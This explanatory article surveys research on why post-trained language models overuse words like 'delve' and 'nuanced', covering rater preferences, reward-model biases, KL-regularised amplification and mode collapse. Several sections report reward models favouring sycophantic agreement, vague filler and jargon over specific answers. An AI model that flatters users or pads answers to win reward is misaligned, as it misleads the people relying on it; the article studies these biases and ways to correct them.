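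Part of Parikh's effect comes from the base model learning to answer questions. To control for this, Parikh took about six popular answers in each category and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the chat models' favourite already came first in 68% of categories before any post-training, compared with 17% expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning left this share unchanged but raised the favourite's average probability among the candidates from 44% to 58%. At least some of the preferences therefore come from pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning strengthens them.

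Preference tuning plays a larger role in the Mandarin pattern, since the pattern's rate rose more at that stage in both models. Peng and colleagues also found that, in the pairs of answers used for preference tuning, the preferred answers were more likely than the rejected ones to contain the pattern, by 14.7% in Tülu 3's data and 26.5% in OLMo 2's.

These percentages are based on small counts. In Tülu 3's data, the pattern appeared in 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones, out of about 272,000 pairs. After adjusting for the length of the answers and the amount of Chinese in them, Peng and colleagues found no clear association in either dataset. OLMo 2's increase at supervised fine-tuning became a decrease when they excluded answers that had been cut off. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used the pattern less than the human comparison texts did. The commercial models they tested used it 2.5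 to 9.2 times as often as people, so whatever causes this heavy use is largely missing from the open models.

Other comparisons of training stages don't point to a single cause either. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 acquired many of their distinctive ways of opening and closing replies during supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then made the two models more alike in wording, but less alike in their openings and closings. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up in supervised fine-tuning. Later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but generally didn't eliminate them.

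Which training stage narrows a model's choices more can depend on the model's size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many different continuations OLMo 2 models effectively chose among when writing stories. In the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning reduced this number by 42.3% and preference tuning by 20.5%. In the 13B model, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%, so preference tuning had the larger effect.

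None of these stage comparisons counts words such as "nuanced" or "underscore" in ordinary English prose, which would be the most direct test of Juzek and Ward's claim. The developers of commercial models could easily run it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chat models in production, describes a team that tracks length, formatting and emoji after each stage of post-training and compares these features in preferred and rejected answers. The same two checks would work for individual words.

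### Whose taste do models learn?

If raters favour certain words, the model's users may not share their preferences. Juzek and Ward discuss raters' dialect, age and working conditions.

**Dialect.** A popular theory is that models' overuse of "delve" comes from Nigerian English, through raters whom AI companies hired in Africa. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a news report of Nigerians berating the American writer Paul Graham for claiming that only ChatGPT uses the word. Their objection suggests that "delve" is an ordinary word in Nigeria, but not that Nigerians use it especially often. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, a collection of samples from many countries, and did not find the focal words especially common in any variety of English. But most of the national samples contain only about a million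 words, too few to compare countries on a word as rare as "delve".

Evidence from other languages also makes dialect an unlikely general explanation. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* found that models overuse words for care or rigour, emphasis, and importance in several languages. A dialect of English could affect word choice in other languages if models carry over what they learned in English, but it doesn't explain why these meanings are so common.

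The rating experiments provide little evidence about dialect because neither had a comparison group in Britain or the United States. Even if African raters prefer the suspect words by 52.4% to 47.6%, American raters might prefer them just as much.

Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so Juzek and Ward suggest that models may be speeding up a generational change in word use. The evidence for this is so far only circumstantial. Participants in their second experiment were 30 years old on average, but they do not report whether younger participants liked the words more than older ones.

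**Hurried judgement.** Raters often have to judge unfamiliar material quickly, for low pay. A rater who can't tell whether a summary of a medical paper is accurate might take "underscore" or "multifaceted" as a sign of expertise. This would explain why raters favour formal words that they may not use themselves. Inattention was common in Juzek and Ward's study, where 158 of 400 participants failed the attention checks. But the researchers excluded these people, so any remaining preference comes from participants who were paying at least some attention. Comparing fast and slow raters, or experts and non-experts, would test the idea properly.

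Slight preferences are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised answers, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. When they had originally called one answer slightly better, they favoured it again only 58.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% when they had called it much better. Random changes of mind tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a small bias that many raters share does not. The next section covers how training could amplify such a bias into a large effect on the finished model.

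Some of the preference for these words may come from other models rather than directly from people. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the supervised fine-tuning data for the 7B OLMo 3 Instruct model includes material from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and a GPT model judged some of its preference pairs. The nationality and age of human raters have less influence on such a model, except through whatever the GPT models learned from their own raters.

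Whether "delve" came from a Kenyan contractor, a hurried graduate or an older chatbot makes little difference to a user who is tired of it, but it matters to developers because human raters' reactions can change once a word becomes notorious. Juzek and Ward repeated their count with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, and found that "delves" had fallen from 183 to 23 per million words, while "underscores" had risen from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have intervened, or its raters may have turned against "delve" in particular, as the participants in India did. Juzek and Ward could not tell which, and they note that their method may also have contributed, since GPT-4o-mini wrote its abstracts from summaries by GPT-3.5.

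## How does a slight preference for a word become a strong habit?

Preference tuning can make a model use a word much more often even if raters preferred it only slightly, for example by choosing the answer containing "underscore" 52 times out of 100. The reward model turns this slight preference into a fixed bonus, and reinforcement learning then makes the word more probable by a factor that grows exponentially with the bonus.

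### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned chat model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its training relies on the formula for $P(A \succ B)$ given in the first section. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. For each pair of answers, the training penalty is

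$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the winning answer and $r_l$ the score of the losing one. The penalty is 0.31 if the winner leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every answer to the same prompt would change nothing.

The penalty depends on which answer raters preferred, not why they preferred it. Suppose raters want accurate answers, and the accurate ones tend to contain more technical terms because their writers were better informed. A reward model can then lower its penalty by giving points for technical terms, which are much easier to detect than accuracy.

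The size of the bonus follows from the formula. If answers with some feature win a share $p$ of the pairs in which only one answer has it, and nothing else distinguishes the answers, the average penalty is lowest when the feature is worth

$$b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the 52.4% preference in Juzek and Ward's second experiment, $b$ is about 0.096.

The reward model already amplifies the preference somewhat. A rater who picks the answer with the feature 52.4% of the time still picks the other one nearly half the time. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so if two answers are otherwise equal, it will always rank the one with the feature higher.

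### Which surface features raise the score?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features common in model writing in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. Long answers often contain more information than short ones, so comparing ordinary answers would reveal little about the effect of length itself. Instead, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both versions. In their jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one that begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

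The rewrites keep the content only roughly the same. In the paper's example for length, the longer version adds mentions of jogging, cycling and the stress hormone cortisol, so a judge could reasonably prefer it for its detail.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and had four open reward models score them. For every feature except vagueness, three participants from Britain or the United States judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions were about language-processing research, and the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

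The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models therefore had almost no preference for or against jargon, which people disliked. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs, compared with about 49% if they had picked jargon equally often but at random.

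The reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time. In one pair, the vague answer calls its subject "a multifaceted research area", while the specific one gives technical details. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. "Multifaceted" is also on Juzek and Ward's list of words that increased from Llama Base to Llama Instruct. This is only one example, but it suggests how a model could pick up such words because they are useful for writing vaguely, even if the words themselves aren't rewarded.

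Lists had the largest effect. The reward models scored them higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked them about as much. Across all five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. All four reward models had learned from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, answers with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and answers with jargon won 54.4%. This is consistent with the reward models learning from imbalances in the data. But the participants in the controlled test disliked jargon, so the raters behind the training data may not have liked it either, and may have wanted something that often came with it, such as detail.

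Having more of a feature correlated with being chosen at an average of +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The researchers conclude that reward models magnify small imbalances in their training data. For lists, however, the participants' preference was about as strong as the reward models', so the large effect there is not evidence that the models diverge from human taste.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

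To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The new pairs trained the reward models to prefer answers without the feature. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary conversations, were enough to change the results.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it, in points | Change in disagreement with people, in points (95% range) |
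|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance. Results for sycophancy and structure got slightly worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had chosen these features no more often than people did. The method is likely to overcorrect because it adds a correlation in the opposite direction even when the original preference wasn't excessive.

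Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use the repaired reward models to train a chat model, so we don't know how much its writing would have changed.

Developers have also overcorrected some newer reward models for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking. An older one favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. When developers correct for one feature, training can also start to reinforce others instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length.

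Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models gave systematically higher or lower scores to answers that resembled particular language models' writing, a bias that bears more directly on verbal habits. They measured resemblance by calculating how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with a panel of others. The correlations between resemblance and score averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Content could explain part of this, since some models write better answers. To the extent that style explains it, a reward model can pass one model's habits on to another.

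### Scores for single words

Most research on reward models concerns broad features of this kind. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing individual words. In that study, ten open reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One of the smaller models gave "felicity" 4.47 points, "love" 4.34 and "wonder" 4.09. The gap between "felicity" and "love" is 0.13, slightly larger than the 0.096 in Juzek and Ward's experiment.

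The ten reward models differed greatly in which tokens they favoured, even when they came from the same developer. That could help explain why so many habits appear in only one company's models. But Christian and colleagues found that reward models generally overvalue frequent tokens, which would not push a chat model towards rare words like "delve". One-word answers are also very different from ordinary prose, where a word's effect on the score depends on the sentence around it.

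### AI judges of style

Developers often have a chat model choose between answers in place of human raters, and its preferences then affect the next model. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 often chose the longer answer even when people had preferred the shorter one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five AI judges chose answers with Markdown formatting 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, but the test used only 30 pairs and two human judges, one of whom was the paper's first author.

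AI judges can also reward ornate vocabulary. Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, took a plain text about a man walking down a rainy street, rewrote it in increasingly far-fetched ways, and had OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rate the versions for literary quality. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models gave high ratings even to near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

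In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) weakened one aspect of literary passages at a time and had two models rate the results. The ratings depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary alone. If judges used in training behave the same way, their preferences would explain overused sentence patterns better than overused words.

AI judges also agree poorly with people on matters of taste. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a test of subjective writing preferences, 14 chat models picked people's preferred answer 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models did so 58.2% of the time.

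### From a small bonus to a large change in frequency

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which researchers call the reference model. For a given prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the reference model and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the new one. Training aims for the $\pi$ that maximises

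$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. Developers set $\beta$, which the deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the penalty on that movement.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must therefore be the same constant $c$ for every answer:

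$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = c$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is thus proportional to the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$. Physicists had this formula, the Boltzmann distribution, long before researchers rediscovered it for language models, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out.

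Suppose every answer containing a certain word gets a bonus $b$, and answers with and without the word are otherwise equally good. Each answer with the word gains an extra factor of $e^{b/\beta}$, so the odds that an answer contains the word rise by the same factor. The table shows how a bonus of 0.096 affects a word that starts out in 1% of answers.

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of answers with the word |
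|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99.3% |

When $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of the word by the raters' odds of choosing it (52.4 to 47.6, or 1.1 to 1). When $\beta$ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds by 1.1 twenty times. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a model trained with a $\beta$ as low as 0.001 effectively has only one answer left. They stress that this is the correct solution to the problem developers set, so a better training algorithm would not prevent it.

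Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Outsiders would need to know both $\beta$ and that scale to do this calculation for a commercial model.

Juzek and Ward cite some direct evidence that small preferences can have large effects. In research on formatting, subtle differences in preference for bold text or emoji during training led to substantial differences in the finished models. For individual words, the calculation shows only that the same thing could happen.

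### How far to trust the calculation

The word's final frequency is very sensitive to the preference rate. The 95% range for Juzek and Ward's 52.4% runs from about 49% to 55%. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a word that starts in 1% of answers would end up in about 0.4% of them at the low end of that range and 36% at the high end.

The 52.4% also applies to whole texts, which differed in many words at once. If ten words contributed equally to the gap of 0.096, each would account for about 0.01, and its odds would rise by only 21% at a $\beta$ of 0.05. The odds would rise by the full factor of 6.8 only for answers containing all ten words.

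It is also unclear whether a reward model could learn such a small bonus for a single word. Distinguishing a 52.4% win rate from chance (by two standard errors) takes about 1,700 pairs in which only one answer contains the word. If the word appears in 1% of answers, about 2% of pairs are like that, so the developer would need nearly 90,000 pairs, more than the Skywork collection contains. A reward model could more easily learn a preference for formal writing in general, because nearly every pair provides some evidence about it.

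Rare words can also get a bonus by accident. Suppose raters are indifferent to a word, and 100 pairs contain it in only one answer. There is more than a one in three chance that the answers with the word will win or lose at least 55 of those comparisons by luck. If 55 wins were treated as evidence of a real preference, the word would get a bonus of 0.2, twice the one in the example. This overstates the risk because reward models don't learn a separate score for each word, but some verbal habits may well have started as accidents in the data.

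The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum. In practice, developers stop earlier, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that PPO, a common training algorithm, only approximates the solution. This would usually make the habit weaker than the formula predicts. But according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a model cannot represent the optimal distribution exactly, a small $\beta$ can drive it towards an even narrower set of answers.

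If this explanation accounts for Llama's 84-fold increase in "nuanced", then at a $\beta$ of 0.05, raters must have preferred texts containing the word about 55.5% of the time. But Juzek and Ward's participants tended to choose texts without it, which should have made the word rarer. Either Meta's raters had different tastes, or much of the increase came from somewhere else, such as supervised fine-tuning.

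### Why repetition doesn't lower the score

A reward model scores one answer to one prompt at a time. It can give a low score to a story that uses "tapestry" five times, but it has no information about the other stories the chat model has written. A story gets the same bonus for a fitting name like "Elara" whether that name appears in 1% or 90% of the model's stories. Someone who asks for 20 stories could therefore get 20 heroines named Elara, even though each story may deserve its score.

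The KL penalty is the only part of the training objective that depends on how common an answer is, and it compares the new model with the reference model, not with human writers. If supervised fine-tuning has already made a word too common, the penalty helps keep it too common. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that when two answers have the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A habit from an earlier stage therefore persists unless it lowers the reward.

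*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising average reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. A common answer would then receive less reward than an equally good rare one.

Human raters also judge one pair at a time, but they can remember earlier ones. Based on Juzek and Ward's percentages, about eight of their 30 pairs had "nuanced" in the high-scoring version. A participant who rated 20 pairs would have seen the word in about five of them, which may be partly why it did badly. Raters who get tired of a word could pass on some of their irritation to a reward model. But if developers spread the pairs among many raters, each may see the word too rarely to get tired of it.

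### What changes with direct preference optimisation

DPO has the same optimum in theory. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for $\pi(y)$ to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

$Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry penalty gives a formula that contains only the probabilities of the winning and losing answers. Developers can train the chat model directly on this formula. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough choices to train on, a 52.4% preference leads to the same exponential increase as before.

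In reinforcement learning, the chat model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. As the chat model uses a favoured word more often, more of its answers are rewarded for it, including answers unlike any that raters judged. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs instead. A phrase that appears in none of them gets no direct reward, though its probability can still change as training changes the probability of similar text.

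Developers also often reuse public collections of paired winning and losing answers, which may come from other models. If the model that wrote the answers isn't available as a starting point, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the new model to imitate the winning answers. The new model then learns the wording of those answers, including verbal habits unrelated to why they won.

Limited data also weakens the link to the formula. Most pairs have only one verdict, so the DPO penalty keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, even if another rater would have chosen differently. How much a word's frequency changes then depends partly on how long the developer trains, as well as on $\beta$ and the strength of the raters' preference.

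## Is word overuse a form of mode collapse?

Some overused words are a symptom of mode collapse, but many are not. Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few answers where many would do. It explains well why a model repeatedly gives heroines the same name, but it is a poor explanation for how a word that the base model almost never produced, such as "nuanced", became common.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, for 20,000 stories, using prompts as bare as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%. Of the stories by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 56% had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Any one of these stories might please a reader, and the repetition only becomes obvious across several. Similarly,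 Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 keeps answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when users ask it to name a random city.

Researchers measure mode collapse by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers with each other. They measure overuse by comparing the model's text with human writing, usually across many prompts. A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other.

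### How much post-training narrows the output

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, but found no meaningful difference when the model followed general instructions. Later studies followed open models through each stage of training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) had successive versions of Tülu 3 70B continue the same poems and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the version after preference tuning 10.8%. About 70% of the drop therefore came before preference tuning.

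The loss of diversity also depends on the training examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two post-trained versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks. The Think version, which learned from the reasoning of only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning in supervised fine-tuning and another 4 points in preference tuning. The Instruct version, whose examples came from more sources, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 points in preference tuning. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity on average.

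A model can evidently tell much the same story in many different words. When writing stories, the Think version scored lower than the base model for diversity of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54) but higher for varied wording (0.80 versus 0.23). The base model's low wording score may partly reflect its tendency to get stuck in repetitive loops.

The chat format may add to the problem. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the special tokens marking each speaker's turn made outputs more alike, even at high temperature.

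### Typicality bias in preference data

Zhang and colleagues argue that one cause of mode collapse is a bias in raters, which they call typicality bias. People tend to like and trust text more when it is familiar and easy to process, so raters tend to favour conventional answers even when unconventional ones are just as good.

They measured how conventional a text is by the average log probability that a base model gives its tokens. They then took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. When the two answers differed in probability by one standard deviation, the more probable one had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful, according to their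 fitted statistical model.

Zhang and colleagues checked four other preference datasets using five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because they did not hold correctness equal in these datasets, and GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers in one of them. The HelpSteer result is also open to some doubt, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

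Models used as raters could also pass on a preference for predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether post-training strengthens this preference in two families of 7B models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable to a model from the other family, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo 2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. But when the same models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The data don't rule out growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most, and larger judges may behave differently.

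### How the bias sharpens a distribution

Suppose a reward model has learned typicality bias from its raters. Its score for an answer $y$ is then

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}(y)$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The previous section showed that training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Since $e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, the result is

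$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises each answer's probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model chooses between two synonyms with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the power is 3. The cubes of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum gives 77% and 23%. Sampling this choice at a temperature of one-third would have the same effect. With a power of 10, the model would choose the first synonym 98% of the time, even though raters had no objection to the second.

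The effect's strength in practice is less clear. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the lower estimate would give a power of nearly 7. But they estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, the total is 200 times the average, so the lower estimate becomes an $\alpha$ of about 0.003. The power is then 1.03, and the synonym that started at 60% rises to 60.3%. A power of 3 would need a $\beta$ of about 0.0014.

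The measured bias is therefore probably too weak to explain the collapse of long answers unless $\beta$ is very small. It could matter more for one-word answers, where the total and the average are the same, but HelpSteer provides little evidence about those. Raters' tastes in preference tuning also can't explain the diversity that Tülu 3 had already lost during supervised fine-tuning.

### Asking for several answers at once

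A collapsed model usually retains the alternatives, and a different prompt can bring some of them back. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They reason that a collapsed model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a range of them.

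In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did. The version of Tülu 3 after preference tuning kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, and 23.8% without it. People also rated pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
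|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities too made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no benefit from this on simple questions with many correct answers. Within 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities with a plain request for a list and 84.3% with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%.

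More varied content can still contain the same verbal habits. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a story starting with "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three stories that all began "Without a goodbye, Elara vanished". Verbalized sampling produced an email from a departing friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ collapsing in mid-song. But two of these three stories used the familiar "not X but Y" pattern to describe the ending. The DJ's music stopped with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence". Three stories are only anecdotal evidence.

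Character names respond better to the same kind of request. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that a procedure built around it cut name repetition by 89% on average across 20 models.

### Models can describe distributions they cannot sample from

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 separate times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 78% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. When they asked it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time.

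The error is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. It averaged 0.52 across five such tasks. Warning the model about its bias left the error at 0.52, and having the model reason step by step only reduced it to 0.43. When the model instead described the distribution in a single reply, as a list of examples or as probabilities, the error was 0.03.

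By the same logic, a model might give a roughly correct estimate of how often people write "tapestry" and still use the word far more often than they do, because it writes each answer separately.

Base models also do this kind of sampling poorly, but post-training makes them worse at it. In the three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the average error was 0.19 to 0.20 for base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for post-trained ones. In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage. One of the three post-trained models, from Mistral, had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

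Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. On some tasks, the logit of GPT-4o's top answer was more than 14 points higher than that of the next. Splitting the probability 70/30 between the two would take a temperature of nearly 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2. In ordinary text, a high temperature would also produce nonsense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a few valid tokens typically get most of the probability, while the other valid tokens are scattered among a long tail of invalid ones.

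A more direct remedy is to train the probabilities themselves. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a small Qwen model simulated a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Before training, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The researchers had the model answer each prompt many times and rewarded each answer by

$$2\,(\text{target share} - \text{share among the other answers})$$

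Suppose the target is 30% heads, and a group of 11 answers contains nine heads and two tails. For each heads answer, eight of the other ten answers are heads, so it gets 2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −1. Each tails answer gets 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2. Training therefore makes tails more likely.

An ordinary reward model can't give this kind of reward because it scores each answer on its own. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training lowered the probability of heads to 4.1%, which is a large improvement but still about eight times the target. Arabi and colleagues worked with finite sets of outcomes such as coin flips. Applying their method to prose would require a target frequency for each word or pattern.

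### Could limited training data be the cause?

Skobelev and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve raters. They measure diversity by the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, and divide this probability for the model by the probability for the human answers it is meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are too varied.

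Suppose people answer a survey question "yes" half the time, so two people agree with probability 0.5. Fine-tuning on one small sample might produce a model that says "yes" 60% of the time, and fine-tuning on another might produce one that says it 40% of the time. The two models average 50%, but two answers from either one match with probability 0.52. Small samples can also make answers match less often than people's do, if the starting model is too varied and hasn't yet learned which answers people favour.

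Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small chat models. On survey questions, three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. In both cases, fine-tuning on more human answers moved the ratios towards 1, lowering those above it and raising those below it.

This result concerns supervised fine-tuning. Skobelev and colleagues accept that distortions from preference tuning can persist however much preference data a developer collects. More data also helps only if it has the right word frequencies. For example, training a model on a million more GPT-4 answers would make it reproduce GPT-4's word choices more accurately.

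### Which habits fit mode collapse?

Sharpening makes already likely outputs more likely, so it fits cases in which a model keeps giving the answer its base version would have given most often. Parikh's one-word answers are a good example. The base model often already ranked the chat models' most common answer first, and supervised fine-tuning made that answer more probable.

For the same reason, sharpening should make many habits rarer. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the base model would use a comma 80% of the time and an em dash 20%. Raising these probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them to sum to 1 cuts the em dash to about 1.5%. Sharpening alone would therefore produce more em dashes only where they were already among the most likely options.

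Words like "nuanced" are even harder to explain this way. Juzek and Ward found that Llama's post-trained version used "nuanced" 84 times as often as its base version. If the surrounding text stayed the same, the word's average probability in the places where it now appears must have been about 1.2% or less before post-training, since no probability can exceed 100%. Suppose "nuanced" had a probability of 1.2% and 99 other adjectives had about 1% each. Raising every probability to the power of 3 and rescaling would lift "nuanced" only to 1.7%. Reaching 50% would take a power of about 25. Post-training more likely raised the word's probability directly, either by rewarding it (or something that often comes with it) or through examples that contained it. It may also have changed the surrounding text so that the word fits more often.

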